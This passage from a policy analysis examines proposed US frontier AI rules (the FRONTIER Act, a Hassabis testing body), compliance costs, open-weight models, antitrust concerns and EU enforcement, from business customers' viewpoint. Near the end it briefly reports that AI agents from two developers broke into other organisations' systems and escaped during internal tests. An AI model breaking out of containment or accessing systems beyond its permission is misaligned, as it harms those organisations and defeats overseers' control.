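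The attack cannot explain everything, because Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and the draft of the Great American AI Act was public by mid-June. Hassabis wrote about hacking, biological threats and an intense commercial race, but did not mention customer demand. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a month earlier, which may also have made predictable rules more attractive to developers.

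The content of the FRONTIER Act is perhaps the strongest sign that customers did not shape it. Nguyen reports that executives at the Council's meetings on AI wanted assurance that the technology is reliable, secure, confidential and safe, so they could reassure their boards, regulators and clients. This list does not come from business customers alone, since officials, academics and AI developers also took part. The bill covers little of it, because its assessors look at catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

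The bill's rules on reporting incidents have the same gap. A developer would have 72 hours to tell the government about the theft of a model's parameters or the loss of control of a model, which would probably include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The rules don't cover the theft of customers' documents. Customers wouldn't see the incident reports, and from 2028 officials would give Congress a yearly summary without the developers' names. If insurers and hospitals had written the bill, it would probably cover their data and models that change without notice more fully.

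### What do businesses fear from the rules?

Businesses that want more oversight can still object to particular rules, which may raise their costs, delay their access to new models or deprive them of cheap open-weight ones. Olson describes executives who fear that new rules would give frontier developers too much power over them.

Assessments would probably add very little to what customers pay. Suppose seven developers each buy two assessments a year at $5 million apiece. The total is $70 million, or about 0.06% of the roughly $122 billion that businesses pay frontier developers each year. If developers passed on the full cost, a company with 200 employees that now pays $39,000 a year would pay about $22 more.

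Delay could be a bigger problem. A 30-day review would make every model a month late but wouldn't reduce the number of models, and customers who are happy with an older model would hardly notice. The delay would do the most harm when a new model fixes a security problem in the old one. A testing body could reduce this harm by letting developers release urgent fixes before it tests them.

Losing open-weight models is a more serious worry. A company that uses ten billion tokens a month would pay about $7,000 at the average price of closed models, compared with about $1,300 at that of open ones. It might also lose the open model it has adapted to its own data.

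Hassabis says his framework could cover frontier models from any country, whether open or closed. Once passing the tests became compulsory, a Chinese developer that refused to submit its next model could not legally release it in the United States. The tests might also be harder for open models to pass, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Testers would then have to judge it by everything it can do, while a closed model could pass because of its filters.

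Whether the body would cover open models depends largely on how it defines the frontier. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. If the frontier included only the few most capable models, most open models would be exempt, but if it included everything within a year of the leaders, as Brundage and colleagues define it, the best open models would be covered.

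Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order against a frontier model would also apply to versions made by changing its parameters, unless the order said otherwise. A manufacturer that had adapted an open-weight model to its repair manuals might have to find out quickly whether the order covered its version.

### Would the rules protect the leading developers from competition?

Critics call the developers' support for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, often makes this charge. According to Olson, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could keep those companies ahead.

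The charge has some merit. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. A fixed cost is also harder for a small company to bear. A $10 million assessment would be negligible for a developer with $40 billion in revenue but could ruin one with $20 million.

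Secrecy can also protect leading companies. When the White House prepared to brief invited companies in August on its framework for reviewing new models, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that uninvited companies might have to decide whether to join the framework without knowing the details.

The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to companies that can afford them, and the FRONTIER Act's thresholds support this. A developer would need a licensed assessor only after spending at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so assessments costing $10 million a year would add about 0.3% to its AI spending. At the lower threshold of $1 billion, a $1 million audit would also add about 0.3%. A start-up with 50 employees would pay for neither, although it might have to publish a report on its model if the model were large enough.

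That addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about control. Under Hassabis's plan, the leading developers would help write the first tests, and the industry would provide most of the money. The developers might design tests that suit their own methods, such as filters that only a company running a closed model can enforce. A strong independent board could prevent this, but it would need people who understand the models and have no stake in the companies.

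The fixed thresholds could also exclude highly capable models. The bill counts a model as frontier only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials may raise that number but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. A future model could therefore match today's best while staying below the threshold, and its developer would avoid checks that applied to an older, weaker model.

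A rule that leading developers support can still be good for their customers. The oversight body Hassabis proposes could stop Google from releasing its models, and Amodei wants an agency with the same power over Anthropic. A customer can judge each rule by asking whether a new competitor could meet it at a reasonable cost, and whether the leading developers would ever fail it.

### How does antitrust law limit cooperation?

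A developer can hire its own evaluator without asking its rivals, but developers that agree to slow down together may break competition law. If four companies sell nearly all of a product and agree to release fewer new versions, buyers wait longer for improvements, and none of the four has to worry about losing customers to a faster rival.

Good intentions are a weak defence in American courts for industry bodies that restrict competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a reason to suppress competition.

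On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made a deal, because rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion independently. Speeches and essays alone are fairly weak evidence of a deal.

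Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, because the legal risk depends on what companies do together. They can probably warn each other about a new jailbreak with little risk. Testing a rival's unreleased model is riskier, since it reveals what the rival will soon sell. Agreeing to limit progress is the riskiest. The body Hassabis proposed might one day coordinate such a limit, which would be much safer legally if Congress had authorised it first.

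For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business association, asked antitrust experts for their views. Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption for AI developers but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber was asking experts, not polling its members. Still, guidance would suit many business customers because it could let developers share information about faults while still competing on prices and release dates.

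### What can customers learn from the US and the EU?

The US government tests some models before release, but customers hear almost nothing about the results. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test new models for risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons (Desmarais, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme*). The testers may get versions unavailable to customers, with weaker safeguards or none (JBizNews, *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*).

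President Trump's June order extended this into a wider voluntary framework that gives the government access up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The White House was still refusing to release information about the framework in November 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

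Without the framework, customers cannot tell whether a released model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one or skipped the review. Most of what they know about government testing comes from the developers' own system cards.

Congress could make the testing centre more secure by giving it a basis in law. The Great American AI Act would do this, but it might also override three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If the state laws lapsed before federal duties began, customers could temporarily know less about these developers than they do now.

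The European Union relies on published powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained that month. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion. One violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to continue for more than three years to cost as much.

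The EU's AI Act also requires a developer to provide technical documentation to companies that build its model into their own AI systems, and to publish a summary of its training data. A software vendor in Munich therefore has a legal right to request documents, while a vendor in Ohio depends on its contract and the developer's goodwill. A hospital that buys the finished product still has to ask the vendor for the documentation.

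The Commission has yet to show how firmly it will use its powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the exercises in which the agents escaped. The Commission could answer that a company selling models in Europe must manage their risks at every stage, and that an escape shows it failed to. If the exemption applies, European law would be weakest for internal tests, which are the hardest for customers to see.

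Customers should treat the opening of an investigation as a sign of suspicion, not a finding, but they can still use it to question their suppliers. A bank could ask its supplier which practices the Commission is examining, whether the bank's data was ever on the systems involved, and whether the supplier will share the Commission's conclusions when the case ends.
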